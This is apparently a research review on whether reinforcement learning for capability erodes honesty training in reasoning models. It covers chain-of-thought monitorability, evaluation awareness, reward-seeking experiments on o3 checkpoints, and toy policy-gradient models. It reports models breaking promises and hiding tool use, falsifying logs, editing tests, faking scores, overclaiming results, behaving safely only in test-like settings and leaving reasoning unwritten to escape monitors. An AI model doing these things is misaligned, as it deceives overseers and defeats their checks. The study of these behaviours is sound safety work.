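For o3, some pressure on the traces is likely, because deliberative alignment includes SFT on selected reasoning.

The better a model reasons without writing text, the more of its reasoning it can leave unwritten. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated. According to a Chinese news account of the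 research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote no working and solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for previously tested models. An outside test on a wider range of tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the model came close to exhausting the available tasks.

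A model of o3's generation would probably have had difficulty carrying out the late o3 checkpoint's long arguments about graders without writing them out. A quick judgement that an answer will be graded needs far less reasoning, and a model could make it and act on it without writing anything. It is much harder to rule out that a model from late 2026 could carry out even the long arguments without text.

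It is less clear whether capability RL itself makes traces less trustworthy. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented evidence that models are poor at controlling what they write in their traces. The Decoder reported that RL with automatically checked answers reduced that control by more than a factor of ten. But in November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that RL and training on model-generated data can increase it. The second paper shows only that an increase is possible, so both findings can be true of different training runs.

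These studies measure only part of the risk to honesty training. AISI, for example, told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words, and 凤凰网科技 notes that there are no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. A model that fails to leave something out when asked could still learn to do so through training. The model in Google DeepMind's run stopped mentioning its hacks without being told to.

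The ability to reason without text seems to come largely from pretraining. Wang and colleagues found that it improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction. A newer model could therefore leave more of its reasoning unwritten before either honesty training or capability RL began. If so, repeating the o4-mini experiment on it would produce less reliable traces at every checkpoint, including the first. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well its traces can be monitored, as The Stack noted at its release.

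Stated evaluation awareness is also becoming a less useful measure because its rate can already be close to the maximum before later training. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. Capability RL raised o3's rate about tenfold from a low starting point. In a model that starts near 96%, the rate could hardly rise even if later training made the model depend much more on signs of a test.

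Researchers may be able to make traces more informative again. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards a model for traces that make its output easier to predict. The stage needs no monitor or labelled examples. They tried it on three models whose traces had become less useful, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

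Applying this training to a copy of the released o3 might make it resume writing out any metagaming it now leaves unwritten in the log falsification test. That would be good evidence that the reasoning had continued without being written down. A negative result would leave the question open, because the released model takes the misaligned action in fewer than one sample in a hundred, and we would equally expect an accurate log whether its trace was about honesty or about passing a test.

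## Does the model's honesty depend on what it thinks is rewarded?

An honest model and a model that only seeks a high score will both write an accurate log if they expect the grader to reward accuracy. Reading their reasoning traces may not reveal which is which, because either model can leave out its reasons. Researchers can instead change what a model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports an experiment that did this with checkpoints from o3's capability RL, the run in which metagaming had increased.

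The experiment measures reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor in deployment. A model that earns a high reward is not necessarily a reward-seeker, because it may never think about reward. Metagaming, or reasoning about the grader, does not make a model a reward-seeker either, because the model can still act on other values.

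### Changing a belief outside the prompt

The researchers used synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to give the model a belief about what the grader prefers. SDF trains a model on generated articles, memos and transcripts written as though some claim were true, so the model already holds the belief when it is tested. If they had stated the preference in the prompt instead, a capable model might have disbelieved the statement or recognised it as a test.

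Most of the experiment concerned trivial choices of coding style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a one-line expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop, and the result is the same. The procedure for one comparison was as follows:

1. The researchers described a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions, and another in which a second authority, such as users, prefers loops.
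2. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents.
3. The researchers finetuned one copy of a checkpoint on both sets of documents together, about 20 million tokens.
4. They finetuned a second copy of the same checkpoint on documents with the two preferences swapped.
5. Both copies received the same programming tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used comprehensions.

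The documents describe what each party wants but never show an AI model acting on it, because a model could simply imitate such behaviour. One is a scripted code review in which the reviewer explains that graders treat comprehensions as a sign of expertise. Another is a transcript of an invented company meeting about OpenAI leadership's insistence on double quotation marks.

### Why the experiment needs two opposed beliefs

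Suppose the researchers had taught the model only that the grader rewards comprehensions, and it had begun to use more of them. It might have been aiming for a higher reward. It might also have inferred that users like comprehensions too, or the documents might have made it more likely to use comprehensions just by mentioning them.

In early trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then finetuned it on documents about a fictional EU law requiring comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the law, so it used comprehensions to please them. Its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the test could not show which authority the model was trying to please.

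Setting two authorities against each other removes much of this ambiguity. The team's shorter post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

$$\text{Grader gap} = p_1 - p_2$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are how often the first and second copies' outputs have some feature, such as comprehensions, after training. The first copy is trained on documents in which the grader prefers that feature and the opposing authority prefers the alternative. The second copy's documents swap the two preferences.

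In this invented example, three models each used comprehensions half the time before the finetuning:

| What the model responds to | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's preference | 70% | 45% | +25 points |
| The users' preference | 45% | 70% | −25 points |
| Only the repeated mention of comprehensions | 60% | 60% | 0 |

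The third model's behaviour changed in the same way in both copies, so the gap between them is zero. A gap of zero is harder to interpret than a large one, because it could also mean that the model never recalled the documents while working.

For most comparisons, the researchers converted each rate *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), before subtracting. Log-odds give more weight to small changes in rates that start near 0% or 100%, where there is little room to move. The first model's gap is about 1.05 on this scale.

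### Coding style across o3's capability RL

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints from early to late in the run. They used three style choices and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the fictional EU law. At each checkpoint, they finetuned 36 models to cover every pair of authorities in both directions for each style choice.

Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three opponents. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, which is evidence that the model had not just become more responsive to any authority it read about. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence for any increase was weak on a set of real-world programming exercises.

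The late checkpoint also recalled the documents more often in its reasoning, which could have widened the gap without any change in the model's motivation. The researchers so repeated the analysis with only the samples whose reasoning correctly recalled an authority's preference. The average gap still grew, but on each of the ten evaluations added to the original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples.

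When the o3 checkpoints mentioned the documents' content, they almost always mentioned the grader's preference. A model that recalls only one of two conflicting preferences has not knowingly chosen between them. Models that the researchers had trained to please a known authority likewise recalled that authority's wishes best. In the most extreme case, one gave the opposing authority's preference correctly only 27% of the time, but training on the opposing authority's documents alone raised this to 100%. Selective recall may therefore be part of reward-seeking, but it makes the results weaker evidence of deliberate disobedience.

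A simpler version of the experiment, which stated the preferences in the prompt, did not show a consistent increase in reward-seeking between the early and late checkpoints. The researchers attribute this to the prompt version being unreliable. Their reasoning is somewhat circular, because it rests partly on their expectation that reward-seeking would rise, but they also have independent evidence. With GPT-5.5, a later model, adding one line meant to make the model think about the test turned gaps of 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour into gaps of 9 and 5 points against it.

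### Broken promises and falsified logs

For the honesty tests, the documents described tasks that an AI system could finish only by secretly breaking a constraint. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the leadership wanted the task finished, while the grader rewarded honestly admitting failure.

The researchers then ran Broken Promises Coding, a test in which the model needs a restricted file-editing tool to complete a programming task. To get access, it must promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. The table gives the share of roughly 300 samples in which the model made the promise and broke it.

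| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Before the finetuning, both checkpoints often broke the promise. In the early checkpoint, either set of documents made this much less frequent, perhaps because both sets contained so much about honesty. In the late checkpoint, from the end of capability RL, the documents had almost no visible effect when they said that only the leadership wanted honesty, but the rate of promise-breaking collapsed when they said that the grader rewarded it.

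In one trace that the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, even if the task is completed. It then reasoned that an honest answer would fail the grader's unit tests. It described its plan in the trace as explicit deception, then made the promise, used the tool and did not tell the user.

The team repeated the comparison on Log Falsification, one of the tests from the metagaming study. The gap between the two beliefs was again small at the early checkpoint and much larger at the late one. Log Falsification is less similar to the documents than Broken Promises Coding is, so the effect is not limited to scenarios that closely match the documents.

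The honesty experiment had fewer controls than the coding-style one. It compared the grader only with the leadership, and had no comparison such as users with the leadership. The late checkpoint may simply have become better at applying whatever it learned from documents, which could have magnified an existing preference for the grader. The coding-style controls are evidence against this explanation, but they do not test it for honesty.

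### Checking the measurement on known cases

The researchers also applied the method to two models whose motives they had better evidence about. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied the models, which it had trained until they cheated on coding tasks by editing the tests. One was based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and the other on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. Kimi K2.5 showed a smaller rise, from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the gpt-oss model became more strongly reward-seeking than the Kimi model.

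To check the method more directly, the team finetuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. Results for the model trained to please users were less clear elsewhere, and the gap slightly favoured the grader on three of the four evaluations. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the finetuning moved it towards users on all four without fully reversing that lean.

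That explanation is reasonable, but it means the method is better at detecting a change in a model than at showing which authority influences it most. The main o3 result is a change between checkpoints, so a constant bias towards the grader would largely cancel out. All of these checks used coding style, so they support the honesty results only indirectly.

### How erosion could stay hidden

When the model believed the grader rewarded honesty, its rate of broken promises fell from 24% at the early checkpoint to 9% at the late one. Under the opposite belief, it rose from 40% to 87%. The run would have looked like a success to a developer who tested only the first case. Honest behaviour can therefore hold steady or improve while the model comes to depend more on expecting a reward.

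A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a model expects the grader to reward honesty in a share *q* of the situations it meets, and expects it to reward completion in the rest. If the measured rates apply in each case, the overall percentage of broken promises is

$$\text{early: } 40 - 16q \qquad \text{late: } 87 - 78q$$

The late checkpoint breaks fewer promises than the early one whenever *q* is above about 0.76. In tests where *q* is 0.9, its rate would be about 17%, compared with 26% for the early one, so it would look more honest. But in ordinary work where *q* is 0.5, it would break more promises, at a rate of 48% compared with 32%.

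The same could be true of the model in the warehouse example that stops and writes to its supervisor. It may do so because concealment would break a rule it accepts, or because it expects someone to check. Capability RL could replace the first reason with the second without changing any test result. The small rise in o4-mini's covert action might then understate how much its honesty reasoning eroded, but nobody has shown that this happened. Running the honesty comparison on o4-mini before and after capability training would test this directly.

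### Limits of the inference

The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so the experiment shows only that reward-seeking grew without it. A model that had learned to reason from the anti-scheming spec might resist the change. The grader gap in the original gpt-oss-120b shows that a released model can also lean toward reward-seeking, but this evidence covers only coding style.

Honesty training might also fail to remove existing reward-seeking, as OpenAI suggested of metagaming. In a follow-up post, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, members of the team list this as an open question. They add that a model that had learned only to satisfy its grader might behave differently without a clear one.

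The experiment used finetuning to implant artificial beliefs, and finetuning can change more than the intended belief. When the team tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would remove its abilities if it scored high on a benchmark, the model sometimes concluded that they had already removed them, and underperformed because of that. Document finetuning might also undo safety training. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training to undo, but this would complicate the proposed test on o4-mini. If o4-mini became dishonest after finetuning on documents about graders, the documents might have damaged its honesty training, so the result would not necessarily show what its honesty depended on.

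Instilled beliefs can also be too weak to guide behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that document finetuning did not protect models against the broader misalignment that reward hacking can cause. In the o3 experiment, weak beliefs would more likely hide reward-seeking than produce the large gaps seen at the late checkpoint. The team searched the traces for signs that the models doubted the documents and found none in about 21,000 samples from the o3 checkpoints, though a model could doubt the documents without writing that it did.

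The definition of reward-seeking covers two motives. A model may want the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a way to protect another goal, for example by avoiding retraining. All of the results fit either motive. According to the follow-up post, the first is more likely in current models, but the second is far more concerning because a model with that motive would have no reason to stay honest once graders could no longer affect its goal. To tell the two apart, the researchers propose changing a model's beliefs about the grader's power over its future, but not its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

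## Experiments on open models: when later training damages earlier training

OpenAI has not released o4-mini's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat its training with the missing controls. They can train open models, whose weights anyone can download, and change one part of the training at a time. None of the experiments below covers the full o4-mini sequence of training a model to reason from rules against deception, then applying capability RL, then measuring deception. Several measure something close to honesty, such as admitting ignorance, and others measure refusals or general skills.

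### When "I don't know" never earns a reward

Ordinary mathematics training can make a model less likely to say that it cannot answer a question. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition problems. They then tested the models on questions with no answer, for example because a necessary fact was missing. On a set of word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate was zero.

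This is unsurprising, because a correct answer earned a reward of 1 while a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earned 0. Any guess with some chance of being right was therefore worth more than an admission. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded admissions of ignorance on them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct admitted ignorance 85% of the time, so RL itself was not the problem. However, the researchers had not given the models any special honesty training. The test also counted only the exact phrase in the answer box, so a model that explained the missing fact but still put a number in the box would have failed.

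In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) come closer to the question of how earlier training affects later honesty. They trained models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, mostly on tasks where a checker can confirm one answer but not the other. In one task, a model judges whether a program is correct. The model can prove that a program is faulty by giving an input on which the program fails, but no test can prove that a program is correct. The model gets a fixed reward whenever it claims without proof that a program is correct, so it is rewarded even when it bluffs by making that claim about a faulty program.

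Their main experiments use logic puzzles with the same structure. In one comparison, two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model went through 160 steps of RL with a reward that gave them an incentive to bluff. One copy had first received 200 steps of RL that rewarded only answers the checker had confirmed. The researchers ran each version three times.

| Honest answers where a bluff was possible | No earlier phase | Earlier phase of checked answers |
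|---|---|---|
| Before the tempting reward | 94.2% | 96.5% |
| Lowest point | 4–15% | at least 67% |
| After 160 steps | 20–47% | 78–82% |

The two copies started out almost equally honest, so initial honesty does not explain the difference. The earlier phase raised the share of honest attempts that passed the checker from 66% to 77%. Under the same reward scheme, an honest attempt then received 7% more reward than a bluff on average, instead of 8% less. The earlier phase also settled the model's answers on the puzzles where the bluffer's verdict is correct, which removed an early push towards bluffing.

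Earlier training can therefore protect honesty by making the model better at earning reward honestly. Anti-scheming training teaches rules rather than skill at the later tasks, so it may not give the same protection. All three protected runs started from the same trained model.

The models that collapsed into bluffing still represented the truth internally. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity on an easier version of the puzzles before RL, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one puzzle of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The experiment therefore measures honesty better than an accuracy test alone would, although these models did not reason from a written spec.

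### Refusals before and after capability training

Later training can also weaken a model's trained refusal of harmful requests. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters before and after RL on mathematics or code. They used five sets of harmful prompts and scored answers from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful). The average score changed by −0.019 after RL, a change indistinguishable from zero, but rose by 0.828 after SFT on reasoning examples. The researchers conclude that RL with checkable rewards can improve reasoning without weakening safety.

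Their detailed results are less reassuring. Both SFT models were based on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, while most of the RL models were smaller, so the fairest comparison uses only models with that starting point. These are the results on the largest prompt set, with 1,000 harmful prompts:

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 9.9% |
| After RL on mathematics | 15.7% |
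| After SFT (OpenThinker) | 27.5% |
| After SFT (s1.1) | 50.3% |

The increase after RL is about four times its standard error, but it did not show up clearly on the four smaller prompt sets. The overall average stayed flat partly because Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a much less safe model, improved. It gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the same prompts before RL, and to 52.6% and 38.0% after two different runs. RL did much less damage than SFT, but it may still have done some to the model that was initially safest.

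Standard tests can also miss the damage. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models to answer harmless factual questions with a search engine, mainly rewarding correct final answers. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama-3.2 model with 3 billion. When the researchers made harmful requests in the usual way, the models refused about as firmly as they had before this training.

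The researchers then tested what happened when the model started searching before considering whether to refuse. The RL-trained models refused less and wrote more harmful queries than they had before RL, often several in a row. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* reports drops of up to 41.2% in refusal and 82.4% in query safety, with damage after as few as 50 training steps. The maximum drops in the full text are smaller, at 23.8% and 69.6%.

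This experiment measures refusal and the safety of searches, not honesty. It is relevant because behaviour from an earlier training stage looked intact until the researchers changed the test. A model trained for honesty could likewise pass familiar deception tests but fail when something interrupts its habit of considering the rules first.

The training questions were harmless. A search query that closely matches a question tends to find the answer, so RL encouraged close matches, and the habit carried over to harmful requests. A small penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent the damage. Yang and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that controlled how safe the queries were. Over 200 steps, RL moved the models about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end of this pattern. A penalty for this movement restored query safety to its original level with little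 loss of accuracy, while a penalty based on a random pattern had no effect.

### Rewards with loopholes

The reward in the search experiment had no obvious loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, an ICML 2026 study, deliberately built flaws into four training environments without telling the models to exploit them.

| Flaw in the environment | Shortcut the models learned |
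|---|---|
| The rules apply only in some contexts | Appearing safe only in situations that resemble tests |
| An automatic metric stands in for quality | Copying text to raise the metric |
| The model can reach its own reward | Changing an exposed score field |
| The model evaluates its own answers | Overclaiming that its answers are correct |

Of the four, overclaiming measures honesty most directly, because the model misreports how good its work is. Low deception rates are hard to interpret because a model may appear safe only in test-like situations. In some cases, ordinary task performance stayed the same or improved as a shortcut became more common, so a developer watching only that score would have seen nothing wrong.

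The shortcuts transferred to other environments in limited ways. Student models also learned them through SFT on a capable teacher's outputs. In several cases, a shortcut was harder to remove from a model that had learned it through RL than from one that had copied it through SFT. Honesty might be fragile in o4-mini for a similar reason, since by Schoen's account SFT produced most of the reduction in sabotage there. But the study concerns unwanted shortcuts, and a habit of following honesty rules may behave differently.

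A model can learn to cheat widely without becoming malicious in other ways. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (July 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov described how they trained Redwood Research's cheating versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. They used a large, varied set of coding environments with exploitable tests and let the models discover the exploits themselves. The models overwrote tests and returned expected outputs they had found in files. The gpt-oss model also replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success, and it often wrote "let's cheat" before it started.

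Both models also cheated more in unfamiliar environments, including a chess task, but mainly when the task resembled their training or the scoring was easy to guess. They scored close to zero before and after training on six tests for behaviours such as sabotage and helping malicious users, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed a test of whether it would disrupt its monitor, both times. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks and a mild preference for using them, rather than a general drive to maximise reward.

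According to Yudelson and Ivanov's review of earlier work, an Anthropic study found broad misalignment after similar training, but AISI found it only inconsistently when it tried to reproduce the result on open models. Both of the models they tested became broadly misaligned after SFT on narrow examples of bad behaviour, so the models are not immune. Yudelson and Ivanov also concede that their RL may have been too weak, or too focused on software, to produce a wider effect.

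In the result most relevant to honesty training, the researchers added a prompt partway through training that strongly condemned cheating. Cheating fell briefly and then rose again, because the reward still favoured it, and in the traces the researchers read, the models never mentioned the prompt. By contrast, o4-mini still cited its spec in most samples after capability training. But o4-mini had practised applying its spec, while the rule in this experiment was only an instruction in the prompt. The experiment also measured cheating, not whether the model would admit to it.

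### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation

The gap between RL and SFT in the refusal results fits a more general finding about forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that RL preserves a model's existing abilities better than SFT that reaches the same performance on a new task. They explain this by how far each method moves the model, which they measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

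$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\ln \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here *x* is a prompt from the new task *τ*, *y* is a possible response, and *π*₀ and *π* give the probabilities of that response before and after training. The divergence is zero if these probabilities have not changed, and large when the trained model rarely gives responses that the original model gave often.

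Suppose a model knows two correct ways to solve a problem and usually prefers method A. In this invented example, SFT uses worked solutions that all follow method B:

| Response | Original model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, method A | 50% | 75% | 5% |
| Correct, method B | 10% | 15% | 85% |
| Wrong | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.31 | 1.49 |

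Both trained models are right 90% of the time, but SFT moved the model almost five times as far as RL did. RL is usually on-policy, meaning the model learns from responses it has just produced. This training makes the successful responses more likely but doesn't push the model to switch between two methods that both work. The researchers also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that policy-gradient training converges to the closest successful behaviour.

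The main experiment used either RL or SFT to train dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use. The RL reward depended only on success and included no penalty for drift from the original model. RL improved performance on the new task and barely changed scores on six older benchmarks, whereas SFT lowered those scores substantially for comparable gains. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

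The researchers tested this explanation further by training a small image classifier, where KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. Changes in the network's weights predicted forgetting much less well. The researchers also built SFT labels that solved the new task with the smallest possible divergence, and SFT on these labels forgot even less than RL. RL's advantage therefore comes from staying close to the original model, which it tends to do by default.

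Later work mostly supports the finding that SFT causes more forgetting than RL. In *GFT* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model diverged most from the original and forgot the most after SFT, but stayed close to the original after RL. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting after SFT in language models, but in a simplified simulation, SFT could cause less forgetting than RL if the original model strongly favoured one kind of response. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the damage from SFT depended on the source of the examples. Training on solutions from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, which beat the RL models on a science benchmark outside the training topic.

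Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that RL preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter model's earlier abilities than SFT, even though RL produced a larger KL divergence. RL also kept 72.5% of the relevant attention heads, compared with 59.0% for SFT, which they suggest explains the difference. The result seems to contradict the KL explanation, but they measured divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one. Their RL run also started from the SFT model, so the experiment did not cleanly compare the two methods. The result is a reason to distrust KL divergence as a general measure of forgetting, but it does not refute the original claim.

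None of these forgetting studies measures deception. The closest measure in *RL's Razor* is one of the six older benchmarks, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

### Loopholes matter even when the model barely moves

RL's tendency to stay close to the original model may help explain why o4-mini's covert action rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.8% during capability training. This tendency protects honesty only where honest behaviour can earn the reward. In the version of the warehouse task without the permitted spreadsheet, the model can succeed only by being dishonest, however close it stays to the original. Training on mathematics without unanswerable problems has a milder version of this flaw, because it never rewards the model for admitting ignorance.

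A developer who tracked only the average divergence over all tasks could easily miss serious damage of this kind. Suppose that 1% of capability tasks are impossible to complete honestly, and that training raises the rate of covert action on them from 5% to 95%. If we count only the choice between acting covertly and not, the KL divergence on those tasks is about 2.65. This adds less than 0.03 to the average over all tasks, a tenth of the movement that RL caused in the harmless example with two methods.

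In the search experiment, a penalty on one specific kind of movement worked where a general penalty for drift had not. This suggests that a developer could learn more about honesty by measuring how far the model has moved on tasks where honesty and success conflict. That would show whether its behaviour had changed on those tasks, but not how it would behave in conflicts the developer had not thought to include.

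## Mathematical models of how outcome rewards act on honest reasoning

RL usually keeps a model close to its starting point, but we cannot infer from this which behaviours it changes, or in which direction. Several researchers have studied this question with toy models, in which training adjusts the probabilities of a short list of options. These are far simpler than a neural network, but they isolate the effect of an outcome reward and make it easier to see where explanations of erosion differ.

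### How reward changes one choice

Suppose a model can respond to a task by doing honest work, taking a covert shortcut or failing. Each option *i* has a score *z*ᵢ, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If option *i* earns a reward of *r*ᵢ on average, the model's overall average is r̄ = Σ π_j r_j. A policy-gradient method, the usual kind of RL for language models, changes each score in proportion to how much a small increase in that score would raise r̄. When *z*ᵢ goes up slightly, πᵢ grows at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), and the probability of each other option *j* shrinks at the rate πᵢπⱼ. Multiplying these rates by the rewards and adding them up gives

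$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,r_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \pi_i \pi_j r_j = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The term in brackets is the option's advantage, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. The probability in front reflects that the model learns only from attempts it makes, so a rare option is reinforced weakly even if its reward is very high. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) contrasts this with training by imitation, which tends to raise the probability of the less likely response. That may be why SFT accounted for most of the reduction in sabotage in o4-mini, since it can teach a habit that the model would almost never have tried by itself.

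### When two options pay the same

The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For two options that both earn the highest reward *r*\*, subtracting one update from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = (\pi_i - \pi_j)(r^* - \bar r)$$

As long as some attempts still earn less than *r*\*, the second bracket is positive and the more common option gains relative to the rarer one. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any number of options.

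In an invented example, a model solves a programming task with a loop in 60% of attempts and with a comprehension in 20%, and fails in the other 20%. Both solutions always earn full reward, yet by the time training has cut failures to 1%, the loop's share has risen to 90% and the comprehension's has fallen to 9%.

The size of this effect depends on the training algorithm. Barzdukas and colleagues note that under natural gradient ascent, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the scores, the ratio between equally good options stays fixed. Chance also affects the outcome, because real training estimates the update from a limited number of attempts. In July 2026 Geodesic, a Cambridge organisation that studies how to prepare models for RL, published simulations in which two equally good options started equally likely. Individual runs came to favour one or the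 other, and they varied more when the batches were small and the steps large.

### When the shortcut pays more

Geodesic also considers a model that can complete 80% of its tasks properly, while a cheating solution always passes. Honest work then earns 0.8 on average, and cheating earns 1.0. The table adds invented starting shares for a model that rarely cheats and shows the push on each score, calculated with the formula above.

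| | Honest work | Covert shortcut | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Share at the start | 97% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Push on the score | +0.0204 | +0.0007 | −0.0210 |
| Share without failures | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Push on the score | −0.0006 | +0.0006 | none |

At the start, the average reward is 0.779. The reward for honest work is only 0.021 higher, but honest work is so common that its score rises about 30 times as fast as the shortcut's. Once failures are gone, the average reward is 0.8006. The reward for honest work is now slightly below average, so its score falls while the shortcut's rises.

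The table simplifies the transition by holding the shortcut at 0.3%. If we follow the equations continuously from the first set of shares, the shortcut's share falls to about 0.05% before it starts to rise. It returns to 0.3% only after nine-tenths of the time it needs to match the share of honest work. A developer who tested this imaginary model during most of its training would conclude that capability RL was making it more honest.

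The climb also accelerates. With only the two options left, going from 0.3% to 0.8% takes longer than going from 0.8% to 50%. The 0.3% and 0.8% figures are o4-mini's covert action rates before and after capability training, but they come from deception tests, not its training tasks, so the calculation doesn't predict how o4-mini would change. It does show that a sharp rise can still follow two measurements close to zero.

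A popular option can still lose when rewards differ, so Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) overstate the case in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* when they call the feedback between an option's popularity and its growth irreversible once it has begun. In this example, honest work has an enormous lead and still loses in the end. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that it must, because every option that earns less reward than the best one eventually fades. Sinha and colleagues' remedy, which divides each outcome's reward by how common the outcome is, would not help honesty. It makes the outcomes' shares proportional to their rewards, which preserves variety among good answers but would settle here at 44% honest work and 56% shortcuts.

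A finite training run may stop long before the shortcut takes over, or may never find it. If the model makes eight attempts at each task and cheats in 0.3% of them, only about one task in 42 includes a cheating attempt for the algorithm to reward. But in Geodesic's simulations with sampled attempts, some starting points that looked safe in the exact calculation occasionally led to cheating because the model happened to try it early.

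### Different reasons for the same action

An outcome reward cannot distinguish between two attempts that produce the same answer for different reasons. Geodesic models this by giving the system a set of hidden patterns of thought, each of which produces actions with its own probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \sum_c w_c\, p(a \mid c)$$

Here *w*_c is the share of attempts that follow pattern *c*, and *p*(*a*|*c*) is the probability that the pattern leads to action *a*. A pattern's reward is the average reward of the actions it produces, so the shares change by the same equations as before, with patterns in place of actions.

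The earlier numbers can also describe a model that succeeds in 60% of attempts after considering the anti-scheming spec, succeeds in 20% after working out what the grader wants, and fails in 20%. When failures have fallen to 1%, the first pattern accounts for 90% of attempts and the second for 9%. If the starting shares of the two successful patterns are swapped, so are the final ones. The success rate is identical throughout both runs, so a developer could not tell from it which model they had. The difference would appear only where the patterns lead to different actions, for example in a task with no visible grader.

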